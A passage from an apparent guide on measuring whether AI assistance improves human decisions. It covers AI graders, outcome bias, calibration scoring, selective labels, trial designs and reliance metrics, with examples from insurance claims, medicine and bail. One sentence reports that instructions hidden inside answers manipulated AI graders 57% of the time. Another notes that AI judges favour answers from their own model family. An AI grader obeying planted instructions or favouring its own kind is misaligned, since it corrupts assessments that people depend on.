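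Expert time is the largest cost in most of these methods, so organisations have a reason to use AI for grading, but early results were poor. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded three AI-written judgments for a Polish legal exam. Although it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave all three 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. In *Savaal* (2025), a study of AI-written quiz questions, GPT-4o's assessments also disagreed with those of human experts, even after extensive work on its prompts.

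Newer models with a good rubric do better. Cope and colleagues (2026), whose study Nagl reviews, had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. When it used a version of the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93. But as Nagl notes, a grader that marks every script three points too high produces grades that correlate perfectly with the professor's, and it may still pass people who should fail.

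The more serious gap for measuring judgment is how AI graders treat unusual but defensible answers. Nagl, who develops such graders, found no study that had tested this on legal work by giving them alternative solutions. A study of Thai bar-exam essays comes closest. Three human examiners disagreed about an answer on a point that the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave a score matching or close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. An office that graded its reviewers this way might mark down a reviewer who noticed something the others missed.

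Staff could also learn to manipulate an AI grader. Attackers who hid instructions inside an answer succeeded in 57% of attempts on average across several rubric-based AI graders. Most of this evidence comes from written answers, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI could assess an interview or a think-aloud recording.

Nagl concludes that AI graders are ready to give feedback on practice work and to assist an examiner, but not to replace one where the grade counts. One promising use is finding files that need a second look. When Cope and colleagues examined the largest disagreements between GPT-5 and the professors, they found mistakes by both.

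That check works only if the grader doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI that helped with the work. Salinas and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour answers from their own family of models, although the AI markers in the physics essay study gave AI-written text lower marks than human text. In the claims office, a grader that overestimated storm damage as the drafting tool did would approve estimates $7,000 too high.

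## What do the results of decisions show, and when do they mislead?

Results can expose an error that every reviewer and grader shares. When the repair bills arrive, the claims office can compare them with its estimates. If the estimates average $7,000 too high, the office will find out, even if its experts all agreed with each other.

Outcome tracking means comparing what happened with the decision records that reviewers wrote beforehand, including how sure they were and why. The office should settle in advance what will count as being right, since people can easily choose a favourable definition afterwards. Confidence matters because a reviewer who was 99% sure and wrong made a bigger mistake than one who was 55% sure and wrong. The reasons help to separate skill from luck. For example, a reviewer was right by luck if she refused a storm claim because she thought the roof was already failing,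 and an investigator later found that the roof was sound but the customer had faked the photographs.

### Judging a decision by one result

People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on this with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the risks were the same in both versions. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't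 count, but their ratings showed the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. The third experiment dealt with this by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man who turned down $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. In the fourth experiment, students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. They predicted greater competence after good outcomes, although they knew someone else had carried out the procedure.

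In the fifth experiment, participants read about a fellow student who drew cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggested that the unknown deck had plenty of red. Yet when the student won both times, and so had switched after a red card, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and only one became less willing. When the student lost both times, and so had made the better decision by switching after a black card, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

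Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger effect. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the original effect smaller.

The result of a single decision can be evidence of its quality. If a manager doesn't know what a reviewer knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect that the reviewer overlooked something. But if the manager already knows everything the reviewer knew, it is a mistake to count the result as further evidence. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider what the decision-maker knew at the time, which is much easier with a dated record. Baron and Hershey warn that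 understanding the bias isn't enough to remove it, so it is safer to score a decision before learning how it turned out.

### Scoring confidence

Over many decisions, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, and the recorded confidence becomes useful. A person is well calibrated if the things to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces to weather forecasting in 1950, measures how accurate her probabilities are overall:

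*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of cases, *p*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave in case *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her honest probability, so she can't expect to gain by overstating her confidence.

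In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

*B* = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the office groups cases by the probability the reviewer gave. Reliability is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the event happened in the group. Despite the name, a lower figure is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Resolution is high when the reviewer can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency, and it depends only on the cases.

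In the claims office, a reviewer estimates the chance that each of 100 repairs will cost more than $20,000, and half of them do.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 claims she thinks likelier to be expensive | says 90%, 70% are | says 60%, 60% are |
| The other 50 claims | says 10%, 30% are | says 40%, 40% are |
| Reliability | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
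| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 |

With the AI, she is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is slightly better. But she has become worse at telling expensive repairs from cheap ones, and her best guess is now right for 60 claims instead of 70. Her overconfidence would have been easier to fix than her reduced ability to tell repairs apart. If the office had read her 90% as 70% and her 10% as 30%, her score without the AI would have been 0.21.

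Practising with an AI can also change real people's reliability without changing their resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the chance that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and then took a test without it. Reliability improved from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. It didn't improve in the two other groups, who saw either more confident and better-calibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. The groups didn't clearly differ in how much their resolution changed. The first group had apparently picked up the AI's general caution without learning which cells were hard to judge. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

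### Forecasting with AI help

Forecasts of world events are a good test of judgment with AI, because neither the person nor the AI can look up the answer. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) ran a pilot study with 30 live questions from a prediction market, where people bet real money on events. On Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better, people without AI scored 14.7 and four AI models working alone averaged 5.5.

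Ming found that the 42 people who had an AI used it in three ways. Twenty-four mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, which is worse than saying 50% every time. The other nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 3.8. The average for all 42 was about 13.6, which on its own would suggest that AI made little difference.

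Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, by how they had worked, rather than assigning them. The nine best forecasters also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any method. Their score was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding the market. Each team also forecast only ten questions, so luck could have had a large effect on the scores.

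In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 991 people to use different AI assistants while forecasting six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. People who used an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2023, made errors 24% to 28% smaller than people who used a weaker AI that gave no forecasts. An assistant told to be overconfident helped about as much as one told to forecast well, but much of that similarity was due to one unusual question. Without that question, the assistant told to forecast well reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

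The study measured how far each forecast was from the true number, so it doesn't show whether people became better calibrated. It also doesn't isolate why accuracy improved, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. The participants may have reasoned better or copied better numbers.

### Results that nobody sees

A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because people see outcomes only for some decisions.

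A lower default rate can make a bank's lending decisions look better when they have become less profitable, because the bank can't see which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. Its loan officers, working alone, would approve 800, and 80 of those borrowers (10%) would default. With an AI's help, they approve only 500 of the 800, and 25 (5%) default. Of the 300 applicants they now refuse, 55 would have defaulted and 245 would have repaid. If the bank earns $1,000 from each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, its profit falls from $400,000 to $375,000, even though its default rate has halved.

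Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compares judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's predictions. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether he would have. Estimating this from the results of released defendants with similar records can mislead, because judges also see things that aren't in the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If judges tend to release people who make a good impression, the defendants they jail may be riskier than released defendants with identical records.

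The researchers relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching them more or less by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes of those cases were known. They then had the algorithm choose which of these defendants to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and compared the results with the stricter judge's. This works only for decisions to jail more people, because there are no outcomes for anyone the lenient judges jailed. An organisation that can decide some cases at random can get the missing outcomes more directly.

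### Waiting for the result

Breast screening has a similar gap, though much of the missing information arrives later. If a radiologist (a doctor who reads scans) calls a woman back, further tests soon show whether she has cancer, but a cancer the radiologist misses may be found only when it causes symptoms. Cancers that appear between screenings are called interval cancers, and *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Not all of them result from a radiologist's mistake, because some grow quickly and weren't visible at the time of the scan.

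The Swedish MASAI trial measured both kinds of result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, an AI marked suspicious areas on the scans and sorted them by whether they needed one radiologist or two. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* reported the trial's detection results in 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancer results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* gives the counts.

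| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a rise of 29%. The false alarm rate was about the same in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

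The number of cancers found is a proxy, a quick measure that stands in for the goal of preventing serious illness and death. It can mislead because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these raises the detection rate but doesn't help the patient. The same caution applies to colonoscopy, where hospitals track how often doctors find precancerous growths.

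Interval cancers are closer to what matters, but the result for them was much less striking. The rate was 12% lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without), but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and they did, but they couldn't show that the rate had fallen.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other roughly 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, while others might never have caused harm. The position paper favors the first, more optimistic explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

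Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity partly shares the detection rate's weakness, because finding more harmless cancers also raises it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%.

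MASAI compared two whole systems, one of which used an AI to decide how many radiologists would look at each scan. The results therefore don't show how well the radiologists judged the AI's suggestions, or how well they would read scans if the AI were removed.

### How many decisions it takes

Measuring a change in outcomes takes many cases when the outcome is rare or the change is small. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that even in MASAI, the rise in detection wasn't statistically significant after the first 80,033 women. Wrong decisions about insurance claims are much more common than cancers, but a small change in their number is still hard to detect.

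Suppose the claims office wants to know whether its reviewers' accuracy with the AI has fallen from 81% to 78%. The standard formula for the number of decisions it needs in each period is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.81 and *p*₂ = 0.78, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.1716) / 0.0009, or about 2,800 decisions each before and after the change. Detecting a fall of ten points would take only about 280 in each period, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

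A reviewer who decides 200 claims a week takes 14 weeks to decide 2,800. But if the office learns the right answer for only one claim in ten, each period must last 140 weeks to yield 2,800 claims with known answers, and by then the office will probably have replaced the AI. The formula also assumes the decisions are independent. If one storm produces hundreds of similar claims and the AI misjudges the damage in the same way each time, those claims provide much less information than the same number of independent claims would.

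Even with enough decisions, overall accuracy can mislead if the mix of cases has changed. In the earlier example, reviewers with the AI got 90% of routine claims and 45% of hard ones right, and 20% of claims were hard, so overall accuracy was 81%. If the share of hard claims rises to about 27%, overall accuracy falls to 78%, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before on each kind. That share is likely to rise when an office lets the AI settle routine claims by itself and sends only the hard ones to people.

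Case-mix adjustment corrects for this. The office works out accuracy separately for routine and hard claims, then combines the two figures using the same 80:20 mix in both periods, which brings accuracy in the second period back to 81%. With more than a few kinds of case, statisticians usually make the adjustment with a regression model. Either way, someone has to classify each claim before anyone knows the result, or reviewers may call a claim hard because they got it wrong. The office can adjust only for differences it has recorded. MASAI had less need for adjustment because random assignment made its two groups similar from the start.

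A small team can't solve these problems by being careful. An investment committee that makes 30 decisions a year would take more than 90 years to make 2,800. If it is right in 81% of one year's decisions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and if only six of the 30 were hard, one lucky guess raises its accuracy on those by 17 points. When a decision turns out badly, the committee can still check its records for something it could have known but missed. To find out whether its judgment is improving, it will need evidence that doesn't depend on results, such as blind scoring by outside experts.

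## Would the same person have decided better without the AI?

When a reviewer in the claims office refuses a claim after reading the AI's recommendation, nobody can see what she would have decided without it. She can't decide again as if she hadn't read it, and hindsight makes her own account unreliable. Statisticians write *D*(1) for her decision with the AI and *D*(0) for her decision on the same claim without it. The office can observe only one of these for each claim.

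The office can still estimate the average difference over many claims, as long as the claims decided with AI resemble those decided without it. Comparing this year's decisions with last year's doesn't ensure that they do, because the claims and the staff change too. Comparing keen users of the AI with colleagues who avoid it has a similar problem, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, but what the office learns depends on what it randomises.

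### Randomising cases or people

The office can randomly choose, for each claim, whether a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation. METR did this with programmers' tasks. A withheld case is one randomly assigned to be done without the AI. Each reviewer handles both kinds of claim, so differences between reviewers cancel out. This design estimates the immediate effect, which is how much the AI helps a reviewer with her current skills.

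But months of working with the AI may have changed those skills. To include such changes in the estimate, the office has to randomise reviewers, giving some the AI for months while others work without it. The invented six-month results from the claims office show how much the two designs' estimates can differ.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| AI users with the AI | 81% | 81% |
| AI users on withheld cases | 75% | 64% |
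| Comparison group, never had the AI | 72% | 72% |
| Effect when randomising by case | +6 | +17 |
| Effect when randomising by person | +9 | +9 |
| Change in unaided skill against the comparison group | +3 | −8 |

Randomising by case makes the AI look almost three times as useful in result B as in result A, but only because the reviewers in B have become worse at deciding without it. Randomising by person gives an effect of nine points in both results, because it adds the immediate effect to the change in skill (6 + 3 in A and 17 − 8 in B). An office that wants to measure the two separately needs to combine both designs, which it can do by randomising people and then withholding the AI on some of the AI users' cases.

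*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that randomised clinicians rather than patients. It compared 52 clinical officers who had an assistant based on GPT-4o with 51 who did not. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers decided against randomising by patient because clinicians who alternated would apply what they had learned from the AI to patients they treated without it.

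Randomising by person requires more cases, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Kenyan researchers planned for a "design effect" of 1.5, which means 9,000 patients would give about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

In a crossover study, each reviewer works for one period with the AI and one without it, in random order. This compares each reviewer with herself, and the random order keeps a busy season from favouring either condition. Medical researchers use crossovers for drugs that wear off between periods. But a reviewer may retain what she learned from the AI, and any skill she lost may take an unknown time to return. A crossover therefore estimates the immediate effect well only if little carries over from one period to the next.

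### Deciding the same case twice

The other designs collect two decisions on the same case. In an answer-first case, the reviewer records her decision, then sees the AI's recommendation and decides again. This comes closest to observing both *D*(0) and *D*(1), and it shows which decisions changed.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used this design with 28 physicians and five cases of rare blood disease. At first, the specialists did better than the less experienced doctors. After the doctors saw the AI's candidate diagnoses, scores rose and the differences between the groups were no longer significant, so the final answers alone would not have shown the initial differences.

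A second look can improve an answer even without an AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then went through the same cases again with AI suggestions on the same day. They weren't allowed to look anything up in between, which rules out research as an explanation for any improvement, but the extra time to think could still explain some of it. The claims office could account for this by asking some reviewers to reconsider their first answers without seeing the AI's.

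A reviewer may also put less effort into a first answer that she knows she can revise, or may defend it stubbornly. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, gives some evidence on whether answering first harms the final decision. Clinicians who gave their diagnosis before seeing the AI's were 82% accurate, which was not significantly different from the 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first. Those with only conventional resources reached 75%. An organisation could therefore probably collect first answers without losing much of the AI's benefit.

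In a parallel panel, colleagues without AI decide copies of the same claims, and their decisions don't affect the customers. This is useful where withholding the AI from real cases would be unethical. The panel compares the office's AI-assisted decisions with unaided decisions by other people, so the office should draw its members at random from the same staff. If the panel members use the AI on other days, the comparison roughly estimates the AI's immediate effect. If they have worked without it for months, the estimate also includes changes in the AI users' skill.

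Panel members know that their answers have no consequences, and they usually see only the file. If they would have released a defendant whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to show who was right.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

The problem of selective labels arises here too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that random assignment still makes it possible to compare judges' errors with and without an AI. Researchers can calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates, even though they can't calculate either rate itself.

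One framework randomises, case by case, whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. It defines two errors. A wrong release frees someone who goes on to reoffend, and a wrong detention holds someone who would not have reoffended. Researchers can count the wrong releases in each group. They can't count wrong detentions, but they can count correct releases, and everyone who would not reoffend if released is either correctly released or wrongly detained.

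Let *N* be the number of people in every 1,000 who would cause no harm if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 cases in each group.

| | With the AI | Without the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 | +50 |
| Wrong releases | 105 | 104 | +1 |
| Correct releases | 595 | 546 | +49 |
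| Wrong detentions | *N* − 595 | *N* − 546 | −49 |
| All errors | *N* − 490 | *N* − 442 | −48 |

Subtracting one column from the other cancels *N*. If 800 of every 1,000 people would have caused no harm, the judges made 310 errors with the AI and 358 without it. If 700 would have caused no harm, they made 210 and 258. Either way, the AI prevented 48 errors.

The two errors may not be equally harmful. If a wrong detention is ℓ times as bad as a wrong release, the AI changes the total harm by 1 − 49ℓ. In this example, it reduces the harm if a wrong release is less than 49 times as bad as a wrong detention.

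Chance still affects the comparison, because *N* will never be exactly equal in two real groups. With 1,000 cases each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 fewer errors to 11 more, so these results are consistent with the AI making no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the court would need about 3,100 cases in each group.

The method also requires that the AI affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A defendant might act differently after release if the judge tells him that the AI rated him dangerous. What the judge sees in one case must also not affect her decisions in other cases. This carry-over problem led the Kenyan researchers to randomise people. Finally, the framework defines a correct decision only by what would happen after release, so someone who would commit a crime whatever the judge decided counts as rightly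 detained, even though detaining him would not prevent the crime.

### What a risk score did for judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime, or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in randomly selected cases.

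In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. So seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but it didn't significantly change the judge's overall error rate or the rate of either type of error. These are interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. But the finding fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the effect of such tools on bail and sentencing "modest or nonexistent".

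The researchers also asked how the formula would have done by itself. No group in the trial followed it automatically, so they could calculate only a range. In 195 of the cases without a recommendation, the judge released someone for whom the formula would have demanded bail, and the outcomes are known. In another 89, the judge demanded bail and the formula would have released the person. The formula's result is worst if all 89 would have offended and best if none would have. Combining both groups in the trial narrows the range.

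Even so, the formula alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. It wasn't clearly better or worse at avoiding wrong releases. Overall, there was evidence that the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the evidence was inconclusive. Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information as the formula.

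A rule that gave the judge the recommendation only for certain high-risk defendants would have reduced errors by about one per 100 cases.

### People and AI together

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

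The average combines very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design for different tasks. An AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying types of bird. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% accurate with the AI. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

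The results also differed by task. When choosing between fixed options, human-AI pairs scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone. When creating something, they scored 0.19 above, although this gain could have been due to chance. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, so the overall result mostly describes people choosing from a list after an AI has made a suggestion.

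These results are now mainly of historical interest, since most of the systems were simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the original studies and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Studies that told people how their decisions had turned out showed somewhat better results for the human–AI pair, but the evidence was tentative.

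Still, the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a shortfall with generative AI too. It also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, an approach almost none of the older experiments had tried. The researchers warn that this comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Trials with physicians

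Some of the best evidence on language models comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

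A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians cases about what to do next for a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. The review cautions against concluding that AI generally helps more with treatment than with diagnosis, because the trials also differed in their scoring and the information they provided.

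More recent trials suggest that how the AI presents its advice matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the system compared the clinician's diagnosis with its own and explained where they disagreed. Clinicians did better with either version of the system than with conventional resources. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared answer formats on radiology cases. Answers with step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' accuracy by about 12 points, while plain answers raised it by 5 and lists of possible diagnoses by 2.5. Neither of the smaller gains was statistically significant.

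The gains also depend on who gets the help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. MedPage Today (2026) reports that in a randomised trial, physicians diagnosing similar diseases were faster but no more accurate with Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the EU. The students' 45-point gain is an immediate effect and doesn't show whether they learned any rheumatology.

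These trials all used written cases, but the Kenyan trial followed 9,691 real patients, and its results were less impressive. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts who read a sample of the clinical notes gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the AI.

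Better decisions may therefore have had little effect on patients, most of whom recovered anyway. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the decisions, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues report that reliably detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

### Should the person step aside?

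If an AI does better alone than with a person, it seems the organisation should remove the person. There is some evidence in medicine that AI does better alone. GPT-4 beat both groups of physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 90%, higher than either group that worked with it, although the difference wasn't significant. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did.

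Some of these comparisons are unfair to the physicians. Those compared with Microsoft's system had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A more general problem is that in a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. The Kenyan AI worked only from what the clinical officer had typed into the record. Without her, the clinic would have needed someone or something else to question the patient and notice that a child was unusually drowsy.

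A person with such information can be valuable even if the overall scores make them look unhelpful. Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 claims, and for 100 of them the reviewer has learned something by phone that isn't in the file.

| | 100 claims with extra information | Other 900 claims | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Reviewer with the AI decides everything | 90 | 760 | 850 |
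| Reviewer decides the 100, AI decides the rest | 90 | 800 | 890 |

The first two arrangements are equally accurate because the reviewer gains 40 correct decisions where she knows more than the AI and loses 40 by overruling it where she doesn't. A manager who sees only the overall accuracy might conclude that she adds nothing. Dividing the claims keeps the 40 correct decisions she gains without losing the other 40. But it is hard to know in advance which claims belong to which group, and a reviewer who feels sure that she knows something extra may be wrong.

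Her advantage may also be temporary. If the office starts recording phone calls and gives the AI the transcripts, it should measure again.

Where the AI has all the relevant information and is already more accurate, the objection is often right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on checkable decisions of this kind, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. With the fake hotel reviews, letting people make the final decision reduced accuracy from 73% to 69%. If the only aim had been accuracy on those decisions, the AI should have decided alone.

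An organisation may have other reasons to keep a person in charge. Imai (2024), in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, mentions that we may want to hold someone accountable, "rather than something". That can justify some loss of accuracy, but the organisation should measure that loss. For the hotel reviews, it would be four more mistakes in every 100 decisions.

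## Do people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice?

An organisation that keeps a person in charge will want to know whether she improves on the AI's recommendations or just passes them on. This is hard to judge from her accuracy with the AI. At the claims office, experienced reviewers are right in 81% of cases, and a new hire who accepts every recommendation is right in 80%. The office can distinguish them using answer-first cases, where it knows what each person thought before seeing the recommendation.

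Suppose a reviewer decides 400 answer-first cases, answering either "pay" or "refuse" in each. If the AI's advice matches her first answer, she keeps it.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 24 |
| All cases | | 400 | 324 (81%) |

Only the 120 disagreements show how she handles advice. In 80 of them, she was wrong and the AI was right. She accepted the correction in 60 of these and kept her mistake in 20 (under-reliance). In the other 40, she was right and the AI was wrong. She kept her answer in 24 of these and gave it up in 16 (over-reliance).

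Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) turn these counts into two ratios in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the advice is right, here 60/80, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong, here 24/40, or 0.60.

The new hire scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. Someone who ignored the AI would score 0 on AI reliance and 1 on self-reliance, and would be right in 70% of cases. A reviewer who resolved every disagreement correctly would score 1 on both and be right in 90% of cases. She couldn't reach 100%, because she and the AI make the same mistake in 40 cases and so have no disagreement to alert her.

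The reviewer beats the AI by only one percentage point because she corrects 24 of its errors but changes 20 of its correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of four cases in 400.

Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on half. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right advice 30% of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 72% of the time. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to right advice more often (39%), though the difference was only borderline significant, and kept right answers about as often (69%). The AI did not clearly improve accuracy in either group, and accuracy stayed around 55%. People can barely do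 this task, so participants had little basis for judging the advice.

Other kinds of explanation have raised one ratio and lowered the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, explanations shown together with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice and worse at accepting right advice. Either design could appear successful if a researcher reported only the ratio that improved.

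### Better judgment or more willingness to accept?

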